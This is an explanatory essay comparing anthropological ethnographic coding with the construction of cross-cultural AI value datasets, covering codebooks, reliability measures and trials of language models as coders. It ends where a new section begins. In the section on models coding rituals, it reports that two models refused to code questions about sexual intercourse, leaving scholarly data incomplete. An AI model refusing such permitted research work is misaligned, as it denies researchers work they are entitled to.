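# What ethnographic coding methods teach about building cross-cultural value datasets for AI

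## How anthropologists code societies and how AI value datasets are made

Anthropologists use ethnographic coding to turn ethnographies into data they can count and compare. An ethnography is a written account of a people's customs and beliefs, usually by someone who has lived among them. A coder reads the account and assigns the society a code, a category or number for one variable, such as whether parents allow a daughter to have sex before she marries. The British anthropologist Edward Tylor published the first study of this kind in 1889. Carol Ember, Melvin Ember and Peter Peregrine estimate in their chapter of Bernard and Gravlee's *Handbook of Methods in Cultural Anthropology* (2015) that about 1,000 worldwide studies had appeared by then.

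AI researchers now build tables of much the same shape. Each row represents a country, or sometimes a single person, and the columns hold answers to questions about religion, family, manners or politics. Researchers use the tables to measure cultural alignment, meaning how closely the answers of a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) match those of a given population. Some also use them to train models to match more closely. In both kinds of table, the conclusions a number can support depend on how it was produced.

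### Values, norms and practices

A table has to separate values, norms and practices, which people run together in everyday speech. A value is something people consider important, such as a family's honour or a young person's freedom. A norm is a shared expectation about what people ought to do, for example that a girl should be a virgin when she marries. A practice is what people actually do. People in a village can prize family honour and expect their daughters to be virgins at marriage even though many unmarried couples meet at night, and everyone there may know about it.

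Some codebooks, the written definitions and rules that coders work from, make these distinctions more clearly than others. Broude and Greene (1986) record norm and practice in separate columns in *STDS07.COD*. One column records the attitude toward premarital sex for females in six steps, from "expected" to "strongly disapproved". Another records how often it happens, from "universal" to "uncommon". Of 186 societies, 130 have a code for attitude but only 109 for frequency.

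The older and larger Ethnographic Atlas uses a single column for what the *Ethnographic Atlas Codebook* (Gray, 1998) calls norms of premarital sexual behavior of girls. One code, "prohibited but weakly censured and not infrequent", combines a rule, a sanction and a practice, and applies to 114 societies. Another 146 are coded "insistence on virginity", which does not show how often girls complied. The column therefore cannot be used to measure behaviour, and its measure of norms includes some behaviour.

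Surveys cover the same subject by asking people for their own moral judgements. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Indonesia, 3,200 people rated in 2018 how justifiable sex before marriage is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The national average of these ratings may differ from the national norm, because a respondent can find premarital sex justifiable and still know that the neighbours expect otherwise.

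Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when another person applies it, or when the same person applies it again. Validity is how well the measure reflects what it is supposed to reflect. The chapter in Bernard and Gravlee gives the example of a visitor who estimates a place's rainy days per year by counting those in a week's holiday and multiplying by 52. Two visitors in the same week would get the same count, so the measure is reliable in that sense, but both would have a poor idea of how rainy the place is. Agreement among coders or annotators (the people whom AI developers pay or recruit to label items) is therefore evidence that a measure is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the measure is valid.

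### From fieldwork to a table cell

Turning a custom into a code takes several stages, and some information is lost at each one. One example is premarital sex in the Trobriand Islands, off the eastern end of New Guinea, where the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski did fieldwork between 1915 and 1918. He watched daily life and questioned informants (members of a group who tell a researcher about its customs) in their own language, without an interpreter. He could record only what he saw and what they chose to tell him.

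Malinowski (1929) published his account a decade later, in *The sexual life of savages in north-western Melanesia*. He described the islanders as very free in their sexual relations, but warned that only a superficial observer would think them free of all restraint. He set out the limits on their freedom by following a typical couple from childhood to maturity.

The Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), a research organisation at Yale University, then indexes the ethnographies. Its staff read them paragraph by paragraph and attach subject numbers from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a list of over 700 categories. The first two digits of a number give the broad subject and the third narrows it. For example, 34 is structures and 342 is dwellings, so paragraphs on a Navajo hogan and on a tent both get 342. Premarital sex relations have the number 836. Before photocopiers, typists made a carbon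 copy of a paragraph for every subject it covered.

An index number marks only a paragraph's topic. A paragraph under 836 may describe a strict ban or complete freedom, so somebody still has to read it, which can be slow. Fischer and Ember report in *Big Data and Research Opportunities Using HRAF Databases* that the "Dwellings" category alone brings up almost 20,000 paragraphs on 292 cultures. In a project on how strictly societies enforce their norms, researchers sometimes read for a week before they could assign values to one society.

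To get from reading to coding, a researcher needs a codebook. The chapter in Bernard and Gravlee divides the work of making a measure into four steps:

1. Define the variable in theory.
2. Spell out what evidence in the text decides where a case falls on the scale.
3. Try the scale on real ethnographies.
4. Check its reliability and validity.

Researchers often have to change a measure after the trial. The chapter's example is a measure of how common extended family households are. A percentage would be ideal, but few ethnographers report a household census. They write things like "extended families are typical". The researcher then has to choose between a small sample with percentages and a larger one coded on a verbal scale, and most choose the larger sample. The resulting scale runs from 4 (very high in frequency) down to 1 (infrequent or rare). One of its rules separates norms from practice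 by forbidding coders to use statements about the ideal household as evidence of frequency unless there are signs that people also live that way.

For the Trobriand case the relevant list is the Atlas column on girls' premarital behaviour. It offers these choices:

| Code | Meaning | Societies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early marriage, at or before puberty | 47 |
| 2 | Insistence on virginity | 146 |
| 3 | Prohibited but weakly censured and not infrequent | 114 |
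| 4 | Allowed, censured only if pregnancy results | 52 |
| 5 | Trial marriage; promiscuous relations prohibited | 10 |
| 6 | Freely permitted, even if pregnancy results | 205 |
| 0 | Missing data | 693 |

A coder who had read only that the islanders were very free would probably choose 6. But the choice between 4 and 6 depends on how people treated an unmarried girl who became pregnant, and that information may be in another chapter, under another index number. Either way, the coder enters a single digit, and there is no separate column for the limits that Malinowski described so carefully.

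D-PLACE, an online database that republishes the Atlas, identifies the cell's row as society Ig2, the Trobriands. It gives 1910 as the principal year the data refer to, which is before Malinowski arrived there.

### The main databases

Anthropologists and historians have built several collections along these lines, which differ in what they hold. HRAF grew out of a survey that George Peter Murdock and others started at Yale in the 1930s, and a consortium of universities has run it since 1949. It supplies indexed text and leaves the coding to its users. In spring 2017, its two online databases had almost 3 million paragraphs from over 8,000 documents on more than 400 societies and archaeological traditions. Because the databases include the original wording, readers can check other people's coding against it.

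The Ethnographic Atlas is a table of codes that Murdock began to publish in the journal *Ethnology* in 1962. Gray counts 1,267 societies in it. *Society set Murdock et al. 1999 'Ethnographic Atlas'* (Murdock, Textor and colleagues, 2024), the D-PLACE version, has 1,291. Coverage is uneven, with 414 of the societies in Gray's count in Africa south of the Sahara and 126 in East Eurasia, a region that includes China and India. Murdock acknowledged that coverage of East Eurasia, the Pacific islands and Europe was thin.

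Murdock and Douglas White published the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample in 1969. They picked its 186 societies from different cultural provinces so that the cases would resemble one another less. White (1988), in *Pinpointing Sheets for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, gives as another reason for the sample that earlier ones overlapped too little for researchers to usefully combine variables from different studies. Because the list is fixed, researchers can combine each new team's codes with existing codes for the same societies. The sample also ties each society to a community and a date. For example, the entry for the !Kung of southern Africa refers to the people of the Nyae Nyae region as of 1950. Murdock and Morrow (1970), in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, warn users that a code for one local group may not hold for the larger society around it.

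D-PLACE, the Database of Places, Language, Culture and Environment, combines datasets already coded by other researchers. It keeps their original codes and links each society to its language family, location and environment. It opened in 2016 with the Atlas and a dataset on hunter-gatherers. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, which built it, has since added the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and a database on western North America.

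Two newer projects go further back in time. Seshat codes historical polities, such as the Western Zhou state in China, in 30 regions of the world to test theories about how large, complex societies arose. The Database of Religious History collects questionnaires completed by scholars who specialise in a religious group, or by assistants under their guidance. One question is whether a supreme high god is present. Respondents can answer yes or no, or say that the answer is unknown in the field or that they do not know it themselves. These last two options are useful for cases like Shang-dynasty China, where specialists still disagree.

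### Three ways to make an AI dataset

The quickest way to get data on people's values in many countries is to reuse existing survey results. Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions: 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question and country, it records the share of respondents who chose each option.

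The test puts the same question to a model and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option. The score for one question is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions. If *P* is the country's distribution, *Q* the model's, and *M* the average of the two, then

similarity = 1 − √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ),

where D(P‖M) is the sum over the options of *p* log(*p*/*m*). With logarithms to base 2 the score runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical distributions. Suppose that 80% of a country's respondents choose the first of two options and the model gives that option a probability of 40%. The similarity is then about 0.65. The average over all questions is the model's score for that country.

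This design preserves disagreement within a country, whereas an Atlas code would have to assign the country a single position. If a country splits evenly on a question, the data show that split, and only a model that also divides its probability evenly gets full marks. However, an anthropologist who doubts an Atlas code can reread the paragraph behind it, while a survey file has no record of what a respondent had in mind.

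A different kind of dataset starts from written statements of norms, and the way it is built looks much more like ethnographic coding. For *NormAd* (2024), Abhinav Rao and colleagues took statements from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site with pages on etiquette in many countries, and had a language model turn them into short everyday stories. For example, a rule that guests take off their shoes could become a story about a visitor who leaves them on. The behaviour in each story is labelled acceptable, unacceptable, or, if the norm does not bear on it, neutral. The dataset has about 2,600 stories for 75 countries.

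A model reads a story and judges whether the behaviour is acceptable. Along with the story, it gets only the country's name, a broad value such as respect for the host, or the specific rule. A model that fails with the country's name but succeeds with the rule lacked information about the norm, while one that fails even with the rule has trouble applying it. In the published results, the best models scored below 82% when given the rule, and people scored above 95%. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. The labels are based on Cultural Atlas pages, so if a page describes the manners of one class or region as those of the whole country, every story written from it has the same fault.

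The remaining approach asks individuals what they want from a model instead of relying on descriptions of groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves, then talked with language models, sometimes about any subject they liked and sometimes about values or controversial topics. Up to four models replied to the opening message of each conversation. The participant scored each reply from 1 to 100 and continued with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 scored replies, each linked to the profile of the person who scored it.

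In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues released a larger successor, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons between model replies, made by annotators in five countries. PRISM has a wider range of birthplaces, but Community Alignment has far more judgements per country. In both, a rating reflects a person's values mixed with other preferences, such as for short answers or a friendly tone. Ratings therefore measure values less directly than survey questions do, but they may better predict what will please that person in a chat.

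GlobalOpinionQA and NormAd are tests. Ratings such as those in PRISM and Community Alignment can also serve as tests, but they have the form needed for preference training, in which developers fit a scoring model to people's ratings and then adjust the language model until its replies score higher. Survey answers can be used for training too, with more work. In *CultureLLM* (2024), Cheng Li and colleagues took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, generated reworded versions of them, and trained models on the answers typical of nine cultures. A wrong label in a test distorts a score, which a careful reader can discount. In training data it can do more harm, because it can change what a model tells its users, who have no codebook to consult.

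The parts of the two practices correspond fairly well, with one exception. In ethnographic coding, the informant and the coder are different people, often decades apart, with an ethnographer between them. A PRISM participant fills both roles, holding the preference and assigning the number.

| Ethnographic coding | AI value datasets |
|---|---|
| Society, at one place and date | Country, or one person in PRISM |
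| Informant | Survey respondent or annotator |
| Ethnography | Survey file, etiquette page or conversation |
| Codebook | Questionnaire or annotation guide |
| Coder | Annotator, or a model that drafts the items |
| Code in a cell | Share of answers, label or rating |

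## Turning a written account into a code

A coder who has found the right passages must still interpret them before entering a number. Suppose an ethnographer writes that mourners swayed and wailed together until dawn, and the variable is whether people at the ritual moved in synchrony. The coder has to decide whether swaying counts, whether "together" means in time with one another or just in the same place, and whether the funeral the ethnographer saw was typical. A codebook can settle some of these points in advance, for example with a rule that one described event is enough, but the coder has to judge the rest.

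The amount of judgement coders need varies a lot between variables. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, report on a dataset for which pairs of expert coders marked six kinds of synchronous behaviour as present or absent in several hundred descriptions of rituals. The two coders agreed 96.5% of the time on singing in unison, but 73% of the time on "generic" movement, meaning rhythmic movement in unison other than marching or dancing. Because the coders and texts were the same, the difference must come from the variable.

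### Low-inference and high-inference variables

Anthropologists call a variable low-inference if a coder can usually find the answer stated in the text, such as whether people grow maize or put goods in graves. A high-inference variable requires interpretation, often with knowledge that is not in the passage. An example is whether a people believe in a high god who cares about human morality. An ethnographer may describe a creator and a long list of taboos without mentioning whether the creator cares whether people lie. Norms tend to be high-inference, because a coder often has to work out what people expect of one another from reports of gossip or punishment.

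Even specialists disagree about whether the Shang dynasty, which ruled in China from about 1600 to 1046 BCE, had a high god. The evidence they read includes inscriptions on oracle bones, which record divination and other communication with supernatural beings. A coder without a specialist's training would probably consult one or two books and enter the view of whoever wrote them. The resulting 1 or 0 would look as certain as the code for bronze weapons, which nobody disputes.

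The Database of Religious History deals with this by letting several specialists answer the same question about the same group. How much their answers differ shows how far the field agrees, provided they all have the same place and period in mind. They may be thinking of different ones.

Another remedy is to replace a high-inference variable with a more explicit one. A team might ask what people do with their dead instead of whether they believe in an immaterial soul. This makes the coding more reliable, because coders will agree more often, but somewhat less valid, because people can bury their dead with great care without believing in such a soul. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, mention the extreme case of a rule that counts how often a keyword occurs. Anyone can repeat the count exactly, but it usually fails to capture the concept.

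Even a variable that seems mechanical to code, such as word order, needs a rule. Russian speakers have considerable freedom to put the object before or after the verb. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of grammar, still assigns Russian a dominant order, because one order is more frequent in texts and more neutral in tone. A user who doesn't know the rule could take the code to mean that Russian forbids the other order.

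A code can't capture everything a passage conveys. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from Malinowski's work in the Trobriands, where men crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A coder could correctly enter "long-distance exchange of valuables: present", but the entry would leave out that the men took the risk because the objects stood for achievement and social standing. In the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's terms, which the paper uses, a thin description records the behaviour and a thick one adds the context that gives it meaning. Coding always turns thick description into thin, so a table is much more useful if each code has a reference to the page it is based on. Pulotu, a database on religion in the Pacific, gives one for every code that its assistants enter.

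### Assistants and specialists

Most projects hire research assistants as coders. In a study using HRAF's texts, two assistants ideally code the sample separately, taking one variable or a few related ones at a time, and the team then compares their answers and resolves the differences. Trained assistants tend to agree with one another more than other kinds of coder do. A project can also plan around them, because they keep working as long as they are paid. But they often cannot tell when they know too little. An assistant reading an ambiguous passage about ancestors may fill the gap with assumptions from their own culture, and people who use the code won't notice.

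Specialists know the sources better, but few of them volunteer, and those who do mostly answer the questions that interest them. WALS, which relied on specialists, covered 2,679 languages and dialects as of 2020, but the average language had a value for only 18% of the features. In Grambank, a newer database of grammar, trained assistants fill in a list of 195 features, and an expert on the feature concerned decides doubtful cases. It covered 1,478 languages and dialects, with values for 69% of the features on average.

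These percentages measure how complete the tables are, not how accurate. Gaps still limit comparisons between variables. If gaps fell at random, a researcher who needed two particular features would find both for about 3% of languages at WALS's level of coverage and about 48% at Grambank's. The work can sensibly be divided by how much inference each variable requires. Assistants can code the grave goods alone, while a specialist should at least check the coding of the high god.

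### Cohen's kappa and F1

To test a codebook, researchers have two people code the same cases and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but it can make coders look more reliable than they are when a custom is rare. Suppose two coders read about 100 rituals and mark whether the participants march in step. Both mark marching present in 8 rituals and absent in 82. In the other 10, only one coder marks it present, 5 times each. They agree on 90 of the 100 rituals, mostly because they agree that there was no marching.

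Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of "present" marks. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

In the example, each coder marks marching present in 13 of 100 rituals. By chance, both would mark it present in 1.7% of the rituals (0.13 × 0.13) and absent in 75.7% (0.87 × 0.87). That makes *pₑ* about 0.774, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

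Computer scientists more often report F1, which compares a coder's answers with a reference set that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the coder's "present" marks that match the reference. Recall is the share of the "present" marks in the reference that the coder also made. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low. If the first coder's answers are the reference, 8 of the second coder's 13 "present" marks match it, and the reference also has 13 "present" marks, so precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.62.

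The same two coders therefore get 0.56 on one measure and 0.62 on the other, because F1 ignores the rituals that both marked absent. Both measures also depend on how common the custom is:

| | Rare custom | Common custom |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it present | 8 | 45 |
| Only the first does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second does | 5 | 5 |
| Both mark it absent | 82 | 45 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
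| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

A reader who sees an F1 for a machine beside a kappa for people cannot simply subtract one from the other.

### Language models as coders of ethnographies

Reading takes up most of the time and money in a coding project, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. *A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs* (Dubourg, Thouzeau and Baumard, 2024) sets out a procedure and lists descriptions of non-industrial societies among the texts a model could annotate.

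Goodall and colleagues tested the idea by having seven models code 121 features in 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures, taken from HRAF's database. Human codes already existed for 115 of the features, which range from whether the ritual is a funeral to how much arousal it produces. *Ritual morphospace revisited* (2020) describes an earlier use of such codes, for 651 rituals, to find the main dimensions along which rituals differ. The other six features were the synchronous behaviours. The models included small open ones such as Llama 3.2 and much larger ones such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

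In most prompts, the researchers gave the model the excerpt, the name of a feature, a short definition and the permitted answers, and asked for a number with no explanation. In a second version, the model coded all the features in a category at once. The researchers also ran this version ten times with the open models and took the most common answer. Coding a whole category at once usually raised the scores a little, although human teams tend to code one variable at a time.

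On the 115 features, mean F1 ranged from 0.12, for Llama answering one question at a time, to 0.41, for DeepSeek and for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39. The models often marked features as present when they were absent. In DeepSeek's best run, average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.36. Accuracy would have obscured this, because most features are absent from most rituals. A coder who always answered "absent" would have been right in about 84% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-OSS was.

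Scores were lower for features that required more inference. The best models had an F1 above 0.60 on the purpose of the ritual and on movement such as dancing, which ethnographers tend to describe outright. Scores were below 0.30 on psychological discomfort and arousal. The odds of a correct detection were 90% lower for scales with several steps than for yes/no features. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar, a model that searches the web, refused questions about sexual intercourse. A team that relied on either of them to code a variable like the Atlas's on premarital sex could end up with an empty column.

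A single expert assigned the reference codes for all but two of the 115 features, so there is no way to tell how often a second expert would have agreed. On the synchrony features, which two people coded, human coders missed an average of 51% of the cases where the behaviour was present and marked it present in only 4% of the cases where it was absent. Suppose the lone expert also missed half of the real cases and invented none. A model that made no mistakes would then have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Omissions on this scale could explain a good part of the shortfall, but not all of it, because 0.67 is still far above 0.41.

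Goodall and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On the synchrony features, the average kappa between two models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 between two people. They conclude that models differ systematically in how they interpret ambiguous descriptions. But two models account for much of the gap. Llama marked almost every feature as present, and Sonar's prompt included only the names of the ritual and the culture and details of the source, without the excerpts. The ten pairs among the other five models have an average kappa of about 0.42.

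The same data allow a fairer comparison of models with people, because Goodall and colleagues report both kappa and positive agreement for the two human coders, and positive agreement has the same formula as F1.

| Synchronous behaviour | Kappa, two people | Positive agreement, two people | Best F1 of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
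| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Generic movement | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The best model did worse than a second person would have on the three behaviours that people coded most consistently, and slightly better on the other three. Choosing the best of many runs for each row makes the models look somewhat better, and they were scored against the code that the two people settled on after discussion. Even so, the gap between models and people looks much smaller here than comparing 0.41 with 0.57 suggests, and it is widest on singing and praying.

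### Why a study of fasting came out better

Syme, Motos and Placek (2026), in *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, got a more favourable result with GPT-4, which is older than most of the models in Goodall's test. Their texts also came from HRAF and described ritual fasting in 56 societies. The variables were yes/no questions on topics such as leadership, sexual abstinence and the sacrifice of resources. Two people coded the texts and agreed on reference answers for 225 of them. On well-defined variables, GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human coders. It also drew attention to things they had systematically missed.

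In a series of posts about an earlier stage of the work, Kristen Syme (2025) reported that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on 5 of 12 variables, marked 3 too often and did poorly on 2. Agreement looked high on all 12 by Gwet's AC1, which gives more credit for shared "absent" codes, but kappa was much too low on 4. For those four variables, coders agreed only about when something was absent. The two human coders also read the model's reasons while settling disputed cases, which helped them catch their own mistakes but may also have swayed them.

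The older model did better, so newer models cannot explain the difference. Text length probably contributed. Syme's coders worked with single paragraphs, while Goodall's excerpts had a median length of 653 words and a maximum of almost 9,000. In Goodall's data, an increase of one standard deviation in length (on a log scale) cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42%. But greater length also helped the models find features that were present, and the net drop in F1 was only about 0.015.

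Research on interviews also suggests that length matters. In *The AI Co-Ethnographer* (Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel, 2025), experts judged whether codes suited their passages without knowing whether a person or a Llama model had assigned them. In structured interviews of about 5,200 words, the experts accepted 81% of the human codes and 76% of the model's. In interviews about twice as long, they accepted 74% and 56%. But the longer interviews were also less structured, and their automatic transcripts contained errors, so even here length may not be the main cause of the drop.

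The yes/no format explains little of the gap, because 100 of Goodall's 115 older features also used it. The definitions are a more likely explanation. Syme and colleagues refined theirs after looking at disagreements. Goodall and colleagues used short definitions without worked examples, and say that a detailed codebook might have narrowed the gap.

An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues supports this. Three people and 13 language models coded 100 political texts for whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases, and the people and models coded the same texts again. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for any number of coders. Agreement between several recent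 models and the people reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were too long for them to follow reliably.

The reference codes also differed. One set came from a consensus of two people, and the other came mostly from a single expert. Nobody has varied all these factors on the same ethnographies, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for the codebook, which is also the easiest factor to change.

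### Trials with models from 2026

The clearer codebook was part of a larger trial in which Nakamura and colleagues replicated yes/no coding tasks from 14 political science studies with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven tasks on which the three human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the coders' average fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The coders were the researchers themselves, who deliberately did not train together, so a trained team would set a higher standard.

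People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% of the time when they did not. This fits Goodall's suggestion, based on only six features, that human agreement sets a rough ceiling for models.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. The models failed by the usual standard, agreement with human coders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the codes two people gave the same message overlapped by 0.52 on average, while those from a person and a model overlapped by only 0.30. The researchers then showed pairs of these code sets to an education specialist who did not know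 where they came from. When the specialist had a preference, it was for the human set in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

That even result combines opposite errors. For 12 codes, the specialist sided with the models more often, mainly because the human coders had missed places where the codes applied. For 15 others, the specialist strongly preferred the human coders' decisions because the models applied the codes too freely. One of these was "tiered scaffolding", or adapting a task to pupils at different levels. The specialist upheld 86% of the disputed human uses of it and 27% of the models'. Teachers seldom name this aim in a message, so the coder has to infer it. Liu and colleagues had only one specialist, and a different one might have drawn the line elsewhere.

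In all three lines of work, on Goodall's rituals, Syme's fasts and Liu's teachers, people applied codes more cautiously than models did. A model's extra "present" codes are therefore worth checking against the text before anthropologists dismiss them as errors. The models in the 2026 trials are much stronger than those Goodall tested, and the results make it likely that newer models would beat an F1 of 0.41 on the ritual excerpts. The trials don't show by how much. Their texts came from political science studies and teachers' messages, not from ethnographers' accounts of unfamiliar rituals, and neither trial includes a model from the second half of the year. High-inference material may remain difficult. A review of the field, *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (2026), cites work in which ChatGPT-4 struggled with themes in Japanese material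 that called for cultural and emotional interpretation.

### Norm items that a model wrote or labelled

Developers of AI norm datasets often use a model to do the coder's job without calling it coding. None of these trials used such a dataset, so what follows is inferred from how models behave on similar tasks.

A language model wrote NormAd's stories from an etiquette website. Judgement enters at two steps, first in turning the website's text into a rule and then in using the rule to label a story. The second step seems to need little inference, since people who saw the rule nearly always gave the expected answer, but their success does not test the first step. A page may mention that many families take off their shoes indoors, and a model extracting norms could turn this into a rule that guests must do so. The trials give some reason to expect errors of this kind. A developer can check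 for them by giving two people a codebook and a sample of the source sentences, and asking them to mark whether each sentence states a norm, describes a practice or does neither.

Reports on such checks should give results for each label. If most stories in a dataset have the same label, overall agreement can be high even when the labels for the rest are nearly random, as with the absent features in Goodall's data. Developers should also look for missing topics. A model that refuses to discuss sex will leave gaps in an area where the Ethnographic Atlas has a column of norms.

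Test scores can also be misleading when one model labels the items and similar models are tested on them. Liu and colleagues found that models overlapped more with one another than with people. In Goodall's study, the two models that agreed most, with a kappa of 0.60, were both from OpenAI. If a model from one company writes the labels, other models from that company may score well because they make the same mistakes, and a model that reads the norm correctly will lose points on those items. Models trained on the labels will learn the mistakes too.

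Using several models from different companies helps, but their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. When all five models in Liu's trial gave a message the same code, people had also given it 63% of the time. And 32% of the codes that people assigned came from no model at all. Online annotators are not an obvious improvement for this kind of work. In Nakamura's trial, 165 people recruited on the internet applied the same codebooks, and they agreed with the three researchers less than the models did. (Asking annotators for their own values is a different task, in which they are informants.)

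Disagreement among models is more useful. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided people, and they recommend using this disagreement to choose which items people should review. Reviewers should also check a small random sample, because models that share an error will not disagree about it. If better definitions resolve a dispute, the developers can correct the codebook and label the items again. Where two labels remain defensible, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result both ways and reporting the range. Suppose a norm test has 100 stories, reviewers find 10 of them truly ambiguous, and a model gives the expected answer on 74 of the other 90. Its score is between 74% and 84%, and a three-point lead over another model means little if it comes from those 10 stories.

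## What counts as one culture

Every code applies to a unit of culture, meaning a group in a particular place and period, and changing the unit can change the code. Two coders can agree that a passage describes a ban on premarital sex but disagree about which group has the ban. The ethnographer may have lived in one village, written about its valley and named the book after a people who occupy half an island. If families in the valley insist on virginity and families on the coast do not, the code "insistence on virginity" is accurate for the valley but not for the people as a whole.

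The Ethnographic Atlas often gives no reason for its choice of unit. In *The Database of Religious History (DRH)*, Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna (2023) repeat an example from a 2021 critique of several such databases by Watts and colleagues. One Atlas unit is labelled "Sumatra", which could mean the villages of one district, the Toba Batak, all the Batak peoples or everyone on the island. The codes describe the Toba Batak, but it is unclear why Murdock chose that group.

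### Naroll's cultunit

The American anthropologist Raoul Naroll tried to replace such choices with a rule. In *Sobre el método comparativo de la antropología cultural*, he lists the definition of the social unit among six problems that researchers must solve before worldwide comparisons can count as science. In *On Ethnic Unit Classification* (1964), he found that anthropologists had used at least six criteria to distinguish one people from another: language, political organisation, unbroken territory, the distribution of particular customs, adaptation to the environment, and the structure of local communities. He used the first three to define his own unit, the "cultunit".

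A cultunit is a group of people who speak mutually intelligible dialects at home and belong to the same state or, where there is no state, to the same network of contacts. Public Anthropology's *Current Anthropology 1964*, a collection of student abstracts, describes the four types that Naroll derived from this:

- **Hopi type:** people without a state who share a language and are in contact with one another.
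- **Flathead type:** people in a state whose members all speak one language.
- **Aztec type:** people in a state with several languages who speak its common language at home.
- **Tarascan type:** people in such a state who speak some other language at home.

In present-day Indonesia, people who speak Indonesian at home would form one cultunit, people who speak Javanese another, and so on for several hundred languages. The World Values Survey file for Indonesia combines them all.

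The rule is useful because a researcher can apply it without first judging how similar two groups' customs are, which is usually what the study is meant to find out. But most of the anthropologists who commented on the paper were dissatisfied with the rule. Naroll admitted he was not satisfied either, though he still thought the cultunit was better than the alternatives they proposed.

### Objections from Thailand and Burma

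Moerman (1965), in *Ethnic Identification in a Complex Civilization*, explains why he could not easily say whom he had studied. He had worked in Ban Ping, a village in northern Thailand whose people call themselves Lue. They told him that the Khyn of Chiengtung "speak as we do", but that they found the Lue of another district, Chiengkhawng, very hard to understand. Grouping people by mutual intelligibility would therefore put the village with the Khyn and separate it from other Lue. Customs did not set the Lue apart either. The Lue around Ban Ping and the Black Thai had both lived until recently in longhouses shared by several families, but some other Lue had not.

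Boundaries of language, government and custom fall in different places, and there may be no clear boundary between one valley and the next. Moerman preferred to start with the names people use for themselves and their neighbours, because these were often the least ambiguous evidence of where a group ended. An ethnographer could then find out which differences people had in mind when they used a name. Naroll saw names as just another criterion to add to his list.

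Naroll and Moerman wanted units for different purposes. Moerman conceded that Naroll's criteria could divide the world's population into sets comparable on those criteria, but he denied that the sets were cultures as their members understood them. Naroll's sets may be adequate for studying whether farming peoples have stricter marriage rules than herders. They are much less suitable for a dataset meant to record what "the Lue" think is right.

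Edmund Leach, one of the anthropologists who commented on Naroll's paper, had a more basic objection to bounded units. In *Political Systems of Highland Burma* (1954), he argued that the hill people called Kachin and the valley people called Shan belonged to one political system, and that Kachin could become Shan by taking on Shan ways. If so, a dataset that gives each people a separate row leaves out the relationship between them, which explains much of what either does.

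Lehman (1967), in *Ethnic Categories in Burma and the Theory of Social Systems*, likewise rejects the idea that the world contains a definite number of societies. His example is the Kayah of eastern Burma. Their state changed its official name from Karenni to Kayah in 1951, and the usual explanation was that they did not consider themselves Karen. But Lehman found that Kayah villagers thought of themselves as a very special kind of Karen, distinguished partly by having princes, an institution they had taken from the Shan. Coding the Kayah as either a separate people or a branch of the Karen would lose some of this information.

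### Barth on boundaries

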